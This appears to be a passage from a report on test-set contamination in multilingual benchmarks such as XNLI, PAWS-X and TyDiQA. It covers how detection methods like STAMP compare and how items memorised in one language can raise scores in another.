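Uppadhyay and colleagues ran two newer tests on seven open models. For STAMP, they had a large language model write nine paraphrases of each item and checked whether the tested models handled the originals better than the paraphrases. STAMP flagged PAWS-X in 19 of 28 combinations of model and language (67.9%). In a version of the quiz where random guessing scores 20%, models picked the original PAWS-X item 47.6% of the time in English and 30.1% in the other languages. These quiz figures are biased upward because they use each model's best result across answer positions.

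The two tests sometimes give conflicting results. STAMP flagged PAWS-X in all four languages for Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, but the model picked the original in only 11.4% of the quiz questions, below chance. Quiz results also depend on details unrelated to exposure. When the researchers gave the models identical mathematics problems under two dataset names, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 percentage points.

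PAWS-X has the most consistent evidence of contamination, from three different methods. The evidence for XNLI is also substantial, while for TyDiQA it consists mainly of one quiz given to two old models and what is known about BLOOMZ's training. None of these tests measures how many points any model gained from contamination.

### Whether leaked items help in other languages

XNLI and PAWS-X have the same items in every language, so a model that has memorised "contradiction" for an English pair could give the right answer for the Thai translation if it matches the two pairs. This would require some alignment between the languages but no ability to judge inference. TyDiQA is less prone to this problem because its questions differ between languages, although a model could still have seen the Finnish questions in training.

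Yao and colleagues showed that a model can memorise test answers in one language and use them in another. They translated the test sets of three English benchmarks into seven languages, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B on one translation at a time, and then tested the models on the English originals. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B.

| Benchmark | No contamination | Trained on translated items | Trained on English items |
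|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 65.3 to 80.6 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.8 | 46.2 to 79.9 | 91.6 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 42.0 | 81.7 to 95.1 | 97.8 |

Training on the Spanish, Italian and French translations raised MMLU scores the most, while some translations of ARC-Challenge lowered the score. The test based on item order flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the two or so expected by chance at a threshold of 0.05. Standard checks on English text can therefore miss this kind of leak completely.

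The experiment is only suggestive for XNLI and PAWS-X. The researchers trained the models until they had memorised the items, which is a much stronger exposure than having a test set somewhere in a web crawl. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the study as evidence that English leaks raise scores in other languages, but it tested only the opposite direction, from other languages to English.

The effect also depends on the task. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English data mixed with none, 10%, 50% or all of a benchmark's test items in Arabic. On MMLU, every model's English accuracy rose with exposure, for example from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. Some of the gain may come from extra practice rather than memorised answers.

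On XQuAD, which supplies the paragraph containing the answer, two models improved, one improved and then declined, and Mistral's score fell sharply at full exposure. TyDiQA also supplies the paragraph, so leaked questions may help less there than on a test of memorised facts. XNLI and PAWS-X are more like MMLU in that they have only a few possible labels.

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studied translation by a smaller BLOOMZ model whose fine-tuning data included the translated sentences of FLORES-200. The model did moderately well even in translation directions it had not trained on, mainly because it had memorised the sentences in the target language. Any test set with the same items in many languages carries this risk.

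If English test items from XNLI or PAWS-X leaked into training data in this way, scores would probably rise in every language but most in English, as in the MMLU experiment, and the transfer gap would widen. If the items leaked in every language, the gap could shrink to almost nothing without any transfer. In both cases, the scores and the gap would be unreliable.

### Current uses and newer tests

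The benchmarks are still useful for comparing encoders fine-tuned under the same conditions. XNLI also remains common in studies of how models transfer. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), for instance, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on 100,000 English XNLI examples and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Huang and colleagues similarly used XNLI to check their alignment score for large language models. When researchers fine-tune a model, they know which language the task data is in, but fine-tuning can't undo any earlier exposure to the test items.

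Newer tests solve some of these problems. STAMP flagged only 1.7% of model-language pairs as contaminated for Global MMLU, 1.0% for INCLUDE and none for MILU, a test for Indian languages. But Uppadhyay and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and prominence seem to predict contamination, so these rates may rise. STAMP may also be less sensitive in low-resource languages, where the paraphrases are worse. All three newer tests measure knowledge, so a low score in one language may reflect missing facts rather than a failure to transfer a skill.

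Scores on some newer tests are already close to the ceiling. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports results on MGSMv2, a mathematics test. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 99.3% in the target languages with a transfer gap of 0.4 points, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 25.9% with a gap of 24.7. A model's settings can affect its score more than the language does. Switching off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode lowered its score from 98.2% to 55.6% but widened its gap only from 1.3 to 2.8 points.

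Other replacements keep the weaknesses of the older benchmarks. Belebele, a reading test with the same questions in 122 language varieties, takes its passages from FLORES-200. The test based on item order flagged FLORES-200 in all seven models, though STAMP flagged it in only 1.2% of combinations. Translation is also still common. In the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues surveyed, 56% of the dataset-language combinations consist of text translated from English, and the tests with the most local content usually cover the fewest languages.
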